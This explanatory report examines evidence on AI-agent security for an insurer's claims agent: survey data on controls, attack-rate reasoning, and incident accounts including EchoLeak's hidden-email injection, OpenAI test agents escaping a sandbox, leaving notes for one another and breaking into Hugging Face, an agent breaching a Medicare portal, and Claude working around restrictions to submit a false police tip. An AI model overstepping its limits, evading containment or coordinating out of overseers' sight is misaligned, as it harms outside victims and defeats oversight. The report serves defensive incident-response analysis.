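Attacks on agents may have been rare because few agents were worth attacking. Few of the AI uses in EIOPA's survey of insurers were agents, and Verizon's records end in October 2025. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were aimed at scrapers and crawlers, the AI systems that visited websites in large numbers. If this explanation is right, attacks will increase as companies give agents more power, and an insurer whose agent already approves payments will be among the first targets.

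Attackers also have easier ways in. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days. A criminal who can use one of these flaws has little reason to study how an AI claims agent reads letters. Criminals would have more reason to do so if companies patched faster, or if AI made writing good prompt injections as easy as running a scanner.

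The other two explanations are less comforting. Victims may not notice the attack, because the log shows a permitted payment by a permitted account, and the insurer's staff could record the payment as an ordinary claims error. Or they may notice but tell nobody, because they are embarrassed and no rule requires them to report it.

The web scans are some evidence that victims' silence does not fully explain why so few attacks are on record. A scan finds the attacker's text whether or not any victim noticed or reported it, and the scans still found few malicious cases. But they cover only the open web and search mostly for known phrases. An attacker who has studied one company's agent would send the text directly to that company, where the scans would not find it.

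| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few valuable agents | Monthly counts of agents that can pay or send data, and of injection attempts against them | Attempts rise in step with the number of agents |
| Cheaper routes | Decoy companies that have both an unpatched server and an agent able to pay | Intruders use the server and ignore the agent |
| Poor detection | Harmless test injections that staff do not know about, sent to agents in real use | Staff and monitoring software miss most of them |
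| Under-reporting | Confidential reports to insurers and supervisors, set beside public databases | The confidential files hold many more cases |

The insurer could collect the third kind of data itself. It might send its claims agent 40 letters with a hidden instruction to add a code word to the file. If the agent obeyed ten and the monitoring caught two of those, the detection rate would be 20 per cent, and each real case the insurer found would imply about five in total. With only ten successful attacks, the true detection rate could be anywhere between 3 and 56 per cent. Real attackers would also hide their instructions more carefully, so the insurer should treat its result as an optimistic estimate.

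The insurer can also count attempts directly by searching the letters it has already received for text that a person would not see on the page. If 300 randomly chosen letters contained none, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its letters do. At 20,000 letters a year, that could still mean up to 200 attempts, so it would be better to have software check every letter. The insurer could then use the measured number of hidden-text attempts in its estimate of expected loss, although the count would miss instructions written in plain sight.

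## Surveys and insurance data on which controls go with fewer losses

Knowing roughly how often people try to trick its claims agent would help the insurer judge its risk, but it also has to choose between controls. One way to learn which controls save money is to compare the losses of organisations with and without each one. Insurers' claims records and surveys of breached companies allow such comparisons, but the best-known figure on AI security gives only one side of the comparison.

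For the 2026 edition of IBM's yearly study of data breaches, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20 per cent of them had a breach that targeted an AI model or application. Of those, 92 per cent lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) repeats another popular figure from the study, that 68 per cent of all the organisations had no governance to manage AI or detect unapproved use of it.

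### The missing comparison group

The 92 per cent figure does not by itself show that weak access controls lead to AI breaches, because firms without an AI breach may lack the controls just as often.

Statisticians often make this comparison with an odds ratio. The odds of lacking the controls are the share of firms without them divided by the share with them. For the firms with an AI breach, the odds are 92 / 8, or 11.5. The odds ratio is 11.5 divided by the odds for the other firms. If 70 per cent of the other firms lacked the controls, their odds would be 70 / 30, or 2.3, and the odds ratio would be 4.9, so the firms with an AI breach would lack the controls more often than the rest. If 95 per cent of the others lacked them, their odds would be 19 and the odds ratio 0.6, so access controls would seem to go with more AI breaches.

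IBM's finding that only 40 per cent of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data allows a rough comparison. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), which analyses the full report, puts the share with an AI incident at 21 per cent, or about 126 firms. The 92 per cent of these that lacked the controls come to about 116 firms, so only about ten had them. If the other 60 per cent of the whole sample, or 361 firms, all lacked the controls, then so did 245 of the 476 firms without an AI incident, or 51 per cent. The odds ratio is then about 11.

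This is better evidence than the 92 per cent alone, but the ratio is probably too high. A manager whose AI system has just been breached is likely to say its controls were not "proper", while a manager elsewhere may think similar controls adequate. If 30 of the 116 firms had controls they would have called proper a month before the breach, the odds ratio falls from 11 to 2. The questions may also differ. ComplexDiscovery explains "proper" controls as role-based access and multi-factor login on the models themselves, whereas the 40 per cent seems to include any access control on models or data.

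The sample includes firms that hardly use AI, which makes the ratio too low. These firms have little AI to protect or attack, so they add to the number that have neither controls nor AI incidents. A more serious problem is that every firm in the study had a breach of some kind, so the study cannot show how many firms with good access controls avoided breaches altogether.

### Governance in the breached firms

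ComplexDiscovery breaks the 68 per cent down into 35 per cent with no AI policy and 33 per cent that were still writing one. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the shares were 41 and 22 per cent. From 2025 to 2026, the share with no policy fell, but so did the share with a finished policy, from 37 to 32 per cent. IBM recruits different firms each year, so the second fall does not mean that any firm abandoned its policy.

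Other measures were even less common. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of firms with strict approval of new AI systems fell from 45 to 38 per cent, the share that trained employees on AI risks from 36 to 30, and the share that regularly looked for unapproved AI from 34 to 29. Only adversarial testing, in which a firm has somebody attack its own system, became more common, rising from 22 to 25 per cent. In 2025 IBM calculated these percentages only for firms that had a policy, so the 45 per cent with strict approval was about 17 per cent of all the firms. If IBM used the same base in 2026, the 38 per cent is about 12 per cent of all the firms.

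Incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20 to 43 per cent of the sample. A firm can report such an incident only if it has traced the leak to an unapproved tool, so part of the rise may come from more firms looking for these tools.

The 68 per cent covers all the breached firms, although Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) applies it to those with an AI incident. It therefore cannot show whether having a policy goes with fewer AI incidents. Comparing it with the 49 per cent of insurers that had a dedicated AI policy in EIOPA's survey doesn't help either, because insurers answer to a supervisor and probably write more policies than hotels or retailers do, whether or not the policies prevent anything.

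IBM also estimates how much each of 30 factors raises or lowers the cost of a breach. In 2025, AI governance policies went with a cost about $147,000 below average, AI governance technology with one $192,000 below, and shadow AI with one $200,000 above. The savings from the 21 factors that went with lower costs add up to $3.8 million, compared with an average breach cost of $4.44 million, but a firm that did all 21 things would not save that much. The savings overlap because IBM looked at each factor separately, and the same careful firms tend to do many of these things at once.

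IBM acknowledges most of these limits in the 2025 report. It did not choose the sample scientifically, so margins of error don't apply. It believes the sample leans towards firms with mature security programmes, and it cannot tell how far unmeasured factors explain the results. The cost figures also can't show the benefit of a control that prevents breaches completely, because the firms that used it would never enter the study. IBM also sells several of the kinds of security product that the report links to lower costs.

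### Least privilege for AI systems

One survey compares incident rates with and without a control on AI systems. According to BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Threat*, 76 per cent of organisations that gave AI systems excessive permissions reported an incident, compared with 17 per cent of those that enforced least privilege. Seventy per cent of respondents said that their AI systems had more access than an employee in an equivalent role. The insurer's claims agent, which can approve payments that most new claims handlers could not, would fit that description.

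The gap between incident rates of 76 per cent at firms with excessive permissions and 17 per cent at least-privilege firms is probably not due to chance, but it could mostly reflect how much AI each firm uses. Heavy users would tend to grant more access because they have connected AI to more systems. Suppose permissions made no difference, and 83 per cent of heavy users and 10 per cent of light users had incidents. If heavy users made up 90 per cent of the firms with excessive permissions and 10 per cent of the least-privilege firms, the two groups' incident rates would still be 76 and 17 per cent.

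The amount of AI use is a confounder in this example because it affects both who has the control and who has the incident. Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured, here by comparing heavy users with other heavy users. The example is extreme, and use alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since an agent that cannot reach a system cannot damage it. But the true benefit of least privilege could be well below the factor of 4.5 that the two rates imply. Respondents also judged for themselves what counted as excessive, and some may have decided only after something went wrong.

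### Eighteen field studies of ordinary controls

Researchers have a longer record of evidence on controls for ordinary IT. Woods and Böhme concluded in a 2021 review that academic studies could not yet show which measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour made more progress on this question in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), partly by including reports from insurers, brokers and security companies, which can see losses that never become public.

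Woods and Seymour accepted a study only if it met three conditions. Its data had to come from real systems that real attackers could reach, which excluded laboratory tests and mathematical models. It had to compare security controls, procedures or technologies. It also had to measure an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, so the number of viruses a program detects would not count. They dropped studies from before 2017 because ransomware and other changes had made it doubtful that the findings still applied. Eighteen studies remained, eleven from industry and seven from universities, with 128 results linking a control to an outcome. The studies' measures differed too much to average, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

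An organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, was the strongest predictor of incidents. Part of it comes with the organisation's size. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. An organisation can reduce the rest of its attack surface by closing unneeded network ports, switching off unused services and tightening settings, which specialists call hardening.

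The speed of installing security updates came second. The cyber insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unfixed critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Two insurers found fewer claims among firms with cloud email than among those running their own Microsoft Exchange servers. At the insurer At-Bay, the yearly claim rates were 0.19 per cent for Exchange and 0.07 per cent for Google's cloud service. This suggests that a deployer's choice of supplier can matter as much as many of the controls it adds itself.

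The insurance broker Marsh compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. It divided the claim rate among firms that said they lacked a control by the rate among firms that said they had it.

| Control | Claim rate without it, divided by rate with it | Cut in claims if the control caused the whole difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Managing powerful accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
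| Monitoring of staff computers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 | 31% |

Marsh tested eleven controls, and multi-factor login came last.

### Why multi-factor login ranks so low

This is puzzling because studies of individual accounts show that multi-factor login works very well. A Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. Google's researchers found that a prompt on the user's own device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing and 76 per cent of targeted attacks.

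Woods and Seymour suggest several explanations. Companies may roll the control out unevenly, so that attackers find the accounts without it. Marsh may have larger clients, whose attackers can get round it. Marsh also tested one control at a time, which can give misleading results. Woods and Seymour found a sign of confounding in a study of ransomware victims, where firms with multi-factor login paid the ransom in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for firms without it. Multi-factor login does not restore lost files, so the firms that used it were probably better prepared in general.

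The two results may also differ partly because Microsoft counted compromised accounts, while Marsh counted insurance claims of every kind, including those that began with a software flaw. In Verizon's breach records, stolen credentials played a part in 39 per cent of breaches. If that share held for Marsh's clients, a control that stopped 99 per cent of such cases and no others would cut claims by about 39 per cent. In Marsh's terms, that is a ratio of about 1.6, not far from the 1.44 it found, so the two results may be largely compatible.

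The same arithmetic makes the hardening result harder to believe. To cut claims by 82 per cent, hardening would have to prevent a large share of the cases that begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee. Marsh asked a fairly general question about "hardening techniques", and the firms that could answer yes were probably well run in other ways. I would trust the ranking of the controls more than the estimated size of their effects.

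Reducing the attack surface and patching quickly ranked highest in studies that used different data, including external scans, questionnaires and claims, and there are good technical reasons to expect both to work.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how well an organisation carries out a control matters more than whether it has one, and they found no evidence to justify making specific controls compulsory. They also warn of a searchlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to see. Anyone can scan a company's servers from outside, so their review has many results on open ports and old software but few on internal controls, such as who may approve a payment.

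### Cyber Essentials and the 92 per cent

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. To get a one-year certificate, an organisation must meet requirements in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, protection against malware and security updates. The basic level is a self-assessment that an outside body verifies, and a higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Two of the five areas, configuration and updates, match the two strongest predictors in the review.

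The scheme's headline figure is also 92 per cent. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, writes for the NCSC that certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely than others to make a cyber insurance claim, citing the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. The minister Clark, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, told an audience in October 2024 that the government could now prove the scheme works. In December 2025 another minister, Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, told Parliament that the government has no data on whether certified organisations had reported incidents, and cited the 92 per cent. All three give the percentage without the number of claims behind it.

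The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy, cites an earlier figure of 80 per cent fewer claims among certified firms, from 2022 data. The increase from 80 to 92 per cent means that certified firms' claims fell from 20 per cent of the other firms' level to 8 per cent. A change that large may mean that the number of claims is small.

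Self-selection could account for some of the difference, since organisations that seek a certificate may already take security seriously. For the 80 per cent figure, at least, the organisations with and without a certificate held the same insurance policy, with the same cover and the same rules about what counts as a claim, but the organisations themselves could still differ. A certified organisation with a turnover under £20 million gets £25,000 of cover at no extra cost if it opts in, while an uncertified one presumably had to buy the policy. Firms that paid for cover may have been more likely to expect to need it, and some that got it free may have forgotten they had it.

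Such differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If certified firms claim 92 per cent less often, the others claim 12.5 times as often. For carelessness alone to explain this, it would have to make a firm 12.5 times as likely to claim, even if every uncertified firm was careless and no certified firm was. Several moderate differences can explain much of the gap, however, because they multiply. Suppose the uncertified firms that bought the policy were twice as risky to begin with, the certified firms' other good habits halved their risk, and certified firms claimed for only half of their incidents. Together these would account for a factor of eight. Certification itself would then cut claims by about 36 per cent, which would still be worthwhile for an inexpensive scheme.

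### Size, timing and opinion

Firm size can bias a comparison in the opposite direction. CyberSmart (2026), a company that sells help with certification, says that about 52 per cent of large employers are certified, compared with 1.4 per cent of those with fewer than ten staff. Large organisations also have more incidents, because they have more staff, more systems and more to steal.

Take 1,000 large firms and 100,000 tiny ones, and assume that certification halves the risk of an incident in a year, from 20 to 10 per cent for large firms and from 2 to 1 per cent for tiny ones. If half of the large firms and 1.4 per cent of the tiny ones have certificates, the results are as follows:

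| Group | Large firms | Tiny firms | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 500 | 1,400 | 50 + 14 = 64 | 3.4% |
| Not certified | 500 | 98,600 | 100 + 1,972 = 2,072 | 2.1% |

Differences in firm size can give certified firms a higher loss rate even if certification halves each firm's risk. Woods and Böhme warn of this problem for security updates as well as for spending. The turnover limit on the free insurance excludes the largest firms from the 92 per cent comparison, but the comparison could still include both firms with five employees and firms with 100.

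The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years. Organisations that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved on all five Cyber Essentials controls by their next interview. Those with minor incidents showed no clear change. A survey that asked only once would therefore find many organisations with both good controls and a recent incident, and readers might wrongly conclude that the controls did not help. Claims under an insurance policy that starts with the certificate avoid this problem because the controls were in place before any claim.

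DSIT's evaluation surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. It did not try to count incidents, because the researchers judged that successful attacks are too rare in any one organisation, and too often undisclosed, for counts to measure the effect of the controls. Among the users, 82 per cent were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 91 per cent said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected in an attack.

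Non-users were about as confident as users. DSIT thinks the non-users were probably overconfident, citing interviews in which users said that certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. This is plausible, but if confidence is a poor guide to the security of uncertified organisations, it is also a weak measure of what the scheme does for certified ones. Users were also more worried about an attack, at 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7 for non-users. The scheme may teach people about risks, or worried people may be more likely to sign up.

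The two groups were not closely comparable. The researchers reached users through the companies that issue certificates, and couldn't tell how many had received the survey. They phoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 of the answers from non-users, a response rate of 6 per cent. They weighted the non-users to resemble the users in size and location, but not in anything else, such as industry or the amount of sensitive data held. Users also said they would very likely have put the controls in place without the certificate. If so, an organisation could get most of the benefit from the controls alone.

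The most common main reason users gave for first getting a certificate, cited by 35 per cent, was that a government contract required it. Because these firms signed up to meet a requirement rather than because they were unusually careful, comparing their claims before and after the requirement would suffer less from self-selection. This study would need to combine the government's list of certified organisations with insurers' claims records.

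### How far the results carry over to AI

None of this research compares losses between organisations that do and do not follow ISO/IEC 42001 (the certifiable standard for managing AI), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or NIST's Cyber AI Profile. Woods and Seymour submitted their review in August 2023, four months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. IBM's 30 cost factors for 2025 include AI governance policies and technology, but no particular framework. DSIT evaluated a scheme for ordinary IT.

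A management system certificate may also be a weak sign that particular controls are in place. DSIT's researchers surveyed 53 organisations certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar structure, so the finding is a reason to doubt that a customer could tell from a certificate for it alone whether an agent's permissions are tight.

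The results for ordinary controls apply best to AI systems when an attacker uses an ordinary weakness. IBM found that the two most common causes of AI incidents, at 27 per cent each, were badly configured cloud systems and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins. Hardening and quick updates work the same way on a connector or a cloud server whether or not a language model is attached to it. If they prevented 80 per cent of both kinds of incident and none of the others, they would prevent at most 43 per cent of AI incidents. That would be a large reduction from measures the insurer should be taking anyway.

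The remaining incidents may be the expensive ones. ComplexDiscovery lists an average breach cost of $5.89 million where prompt injection was involved and $4.37 million where a connected application or plug-in was compromised. These averages probably come from few cases. In 2025, 17 per cent of firms with an AI incident reported prompt injection, and the same share in 2026 would be about 21 firms.

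For each ordinary control, the insurer can ask whether the reason it works still applies to the claims agent:

- Limits on powerful accounts still work, whatever makes the agent go wrong.
- Multi-factor login stops an intruder with a stolen password from opening the staff assistant. It does nothing about a malicious letter, which reaches the claims agent through the normal inbox.
- Updates fix the software around the model, but usually not the model itself.
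- Malware protection looks for harmful code, so it misses a prompt injection written in ordinary sentences.

The Marsh ratios themselves should not be applied to AI agents. Managing powerful accounts was associated with claims at about a third of the usual rate, but Marsh's clients were limiting the access of people and ordinary programs. Limiting an agent's access may reduce claims more, because the agent constantly reads text from strangers, or less, if it needs most of its access to do its job.

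Woods and Seymour point out that none of the measures they reviewed would stop a faked voice or video of a company's leader, because the attacker does not have to break into anything. They saw no evidence in 2023 that such fakes were a major risk. In IBM's 2026 study, attackers used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, and deepfakes and impersonation made up 45 per cent of those, or about 11 per cent of all malicious breaches. The insurer's finance team needs a rule about calling back on a known number, and a scan of its servers would not show whether it has one.

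Testing whether an AI control reduces losses would require many organisations. If 1 per cent of firms with an AI agent made a claim because of it each year, and a control such as a payment cap halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 firms with the control and 4,700 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. EIOPA's survey of insurers found only 84 uses of agents. A single industry will not have enough cases for some time, unless losses turn out to be much more common than this.

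Cyber insurers are in the best position to collect the data. They could ask every applicant whether it runs AI agents, what those agents can do without human approval, and how many documents from outsiders the agents read. Applicants would answer before any loss, so hindsight could not bias their answers. The number of documents would help separate the effect of the controls from the effect of heavy use.

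## Reports of real incidents

Until cyber insurers collect such claims data, much of the evidence on AI agents in real use consists of accounts of single incidents. Unlike a claim rate, an account can show step by step how something went wrong. Some incidents begin with an outside attacker, while in others an agent oversteps its limits without being told to. The harm can fall on the organisation that runs the AI or on an unconnected outsider.

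### EchoLeak and Salesloft Drift

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads employees' mail and files much like the insurer's staff assistant. Researchers at Aim Security found it and told Microsoft in early 2025. An attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions to steal data through a web address, as in the earlier example. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several protections in turn, including a filter for injected instructions and a rule that removed outside links.

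Microsoft therefore had a filter but lacked a rule that kept confidential data out of any answer that a stranger's email had influenced. FIDES enforces this kind of rule. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said that it knew of no customer whose data had been stolen. Deployers had nothing to install and could have done little about the flaw themselves. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside later flaws in Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot.

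In the Salesloft Drift case, the attackers used stolen access tokens and did not need to trick a model. Drift is a website chatbot, and many companies using it had connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they keep customer records. The connection uses a token, a stored key that lets one service act inside another without a password. Salesloft, which sells Drift, found that an intruder had been in its code storage between March and June 2025 and had later obtained the tokens. Google's threat intelligence group reported that the thief used them from 8 August to copy customers' records and search them for passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, about five months after the first intrusion.

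Google estimated that the attack affected more than 700 organisations. These were deployers, and the harm could spread to their own customers. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 104 of its own access tokens in the support messages that the thief had copied. Salesloft had failed to protect the stolen Drift tokens, but deployers could also have limited where the tokens worked. Okta, which sells login software, had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from listed addresses. It reported that somebody tried a stolen Drift token on the account and the account refused it. Okta is a single company with a commercial reason to report this, but the comparison is unusually good evidence for the control because the same attack succeeded elsewhere at the same time.

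### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in a sealed environment, with some safeguards switched off so that it could measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to get software packages through one internal server, and this server became their way out. OpenAI gives the following timeline in its technical report:

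- By 13 May, agents in training runs were leaving notes for one another on the server.
- By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the network. Responders traced it to a security test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
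- On 4 July the server failed under the agents' activity. Responders found that somebody had administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the routes they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.
- Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, using login details that its users had left exposed on the web together with flaws in its systems.
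- On 19 July OpenAI detected suspicious activity, and the next day it informed Hugging Face.

The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets), obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected it.

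The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing. OpenAI's timeline is more instructive because it shows that several people saw parts of the activity. The technical gaps were a login that many test runs shared and an isolation scheme that depended heavily on one server. The monitoring worked on 27 June, and the responders even found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that when the server failed more than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant. An insurer could make a similar mistake if a claims handler noticed its AI agent splitting payments but nobody with the authority to switch the agent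 off was told.

This was a control incident for OpenAI, since nobody had instructed its agents to break in, but an ordinary intrusion by an outsider for Hugging Face. Its category would therefore depend on who reported it.

### A health portal and a police website

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government learned of it only in September. Parnes's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) puts the delay at 84 days. Restricting the agent to a short list of permitted addresses would have kept it away from the portal, unless its task required access to the portal.

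In July Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days, by Parnes's count. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little police time, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time. Anthropic disclosed the tip together with other unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic lacked a barrier between test agents and live websites, and has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

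| Case | Who ran the AI | Who was harmed | Main missing control | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Companies using Copilot, on Microsoft's servers | Nobody, as far as Microsoft knows | A rule to keep private data out of answers that outsiders can influence | Several months from the researchers' report to the repair |
| Salesloft Drift | Companies using the chatbot | Those companies and some of their customers | Protection and restriction of tokens | 12 days from the first copying to revocation |
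| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Separate logins, stronger isolation and a rule for stopping a test | 8 days from the start of the break-in to OpenAI's detection |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | An Australian government service | Limits on which outside systems an agent can reach | 84 days until the government knew |
| Police tip | Anthropic | Philadelphia police | A barrier between test agents and live websites | 72 days until detection |

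The times in the last column measure different things. The 84 days for the Medicare portal include both the time to notice the breach and the time to tell the victim, and a better monitor would shorten only the first.

In the last three cases, the AI developers ran the agents, so these cases are a less direct guide to what happens at companies that use finished products. They also suggest that organisations that use no AI can be affected by other organisations' agents, since the police could not have prevented the tip by controlling their own agents.

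### The October 2026 practices

Three US agencies responded to incidents of this kind with ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though deployers can use it too. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. As National Law Review summarises them, the practices include the following steps:

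| Practice | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need and route network traffic through a monitored gateway |
| 2. Readiness | Score incidents by severity, hold drills and let outsiders report problems |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, the software around it and the network |
| 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from the logs and attack the monitors as a test |
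| 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, including actions that the system refused |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials they reached |
| 7. Recovery | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if they were not the final target |
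| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then volunteer further details to NIST and the NSA |
| 10. Public information | Publish what others can learn from, preferably after an independent audit |

The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but had a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. By that definition, OpenAI had at least a near-miss on 27 June. The practices would then have called for pausing similar agents and checking containment before a restart. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, but the tests resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Replaying the first incident might not have exposed the second route, because that route used a different flaw. To expose it, OpenAI would have needed the broader assumption in practice 1 that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

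The insurer could adopt many of the practices for its claims agent, including the shutdown mechanism, the logs and the channel for outside reports, but it cannot preserve the weights of a model that somebody else hosts. National Law Review expects the document's new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires, so a cyber insurer may soon ask the company how many control incidents it has had.

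### Outside victims and identity logs

Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and investigating intrusions in cloud systems. He criticises the practices for leaving out the victims of rogue agents and the identity logs, which record the account behind each login and action. Mitiga would benefit if more companies collected and searched such logs, but the cases support part of his argument. The Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. Hugging Face had to investigate its own intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, and the agents had entered with valid user logins. A victim cannot read the reasoning of another organisation's agent, so its own records of logins and actions may be its only evidence.

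NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to notify affected parties and, according to National Law Review, to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. They also recommend least privilege and revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov reports that they refer readers to a separate NIST and CISA document on protecting identity tokens. This answers the criticism that they ignore victims, but only for victims of operators that notice and report their incidents. The practices are for organisations that run agents, and a company that finds a suspicious login needs different instructions.

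Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by another vendor, BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The company's expert takes a different view of the guidance and considers identity its strongest part, even though the agencies seldom use the word. But he doubts that investigators can apply the distinction between an agent that overstepped and one that obeyed an attacker, because they rarely know at the start why the agent acted. This is a reasonable objection to using the distinction in the first hour. If the claims agent sends €9,000 to an unknown account, the insurer should block the agent and its credentials before it asks whether a letter contained hidden instructions. The distinction matters later, when the insurer decides what to repair.

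### What incident records leave out

The insurer will be able to answer that later question only if it has kept the evidence. For their proposal on reporting, Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from companies and universities. They argue that existing schemes suit systems in which one input produces one output, whereas an incident with an agent unfolds over many steps. They want reports on security incidents involving agents to record:

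- the messages, the reasoning and the outside data that the agent used, with the origin of that data
- everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory
- the tools it could use and the ones it did use, with the exact arguments and responses
- the freedom it had by design and the freedom it had in practice
- the identity it acted under, and who or what delegated the task
- the other agents involved and the messages between them

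For example, the insurer's agent paid the €14,000 claim in two parts, and the payment log shows two permitted transactions. A record of this kind would show that the agent read the cap, split the sum and used an account authorised for both payments. It would also show whether the claimant's letter had suggested the split.

Public databases hold far less information. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. Nearly every entry has a title, description and date, and names the alleged deployer, the system and those harmed. The fields for causes and types of harm are optional and filled in inconsistently. A second database, AVID, had only ten reports of concrete incidents. Researchers could use these records to find cases like the claims agent's, but they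 usually couldn't tell how many of those cases a limit on the total paid per claim would have stopped.

Some evidence disappears before anyone writes a report. EU law requires logs for high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a false memory planted by an attacker may go unnoticed for longer. If a letter made the claims agent store a false note about a garage in January and an auditor noticed the payments in September, the log showing how the letter changed the memory might already have been deleted. Running the agent again may not help. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

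Legal duties to report also have gaps. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromise triggers this duty only if it causes harm. A flaw like EchoLeak, which has no known victims, would fall outside it. In the United States, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam told the Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. He supports bills that would create independent oversight of AI developers and a way to shut down dangerous models.

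More logging also creates risks. The insurer's full record would contain claimants' medical letters, and an attacker might provoke an incident just to get secrets into the report about it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence an organisation keeps from the smaller part it discloses. For the disclosed part, they suggest fixed categories in place of narrative, broad enough that nobody can identify a company from a rare combination. Their model is European aviation, where the law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes names and protects the people who report from punishment. Their scheme is preliminary, and they leave open which fields should be compulsory.

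NIST is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans a community of interest for exchanging lessons and may update its guidance on logs.

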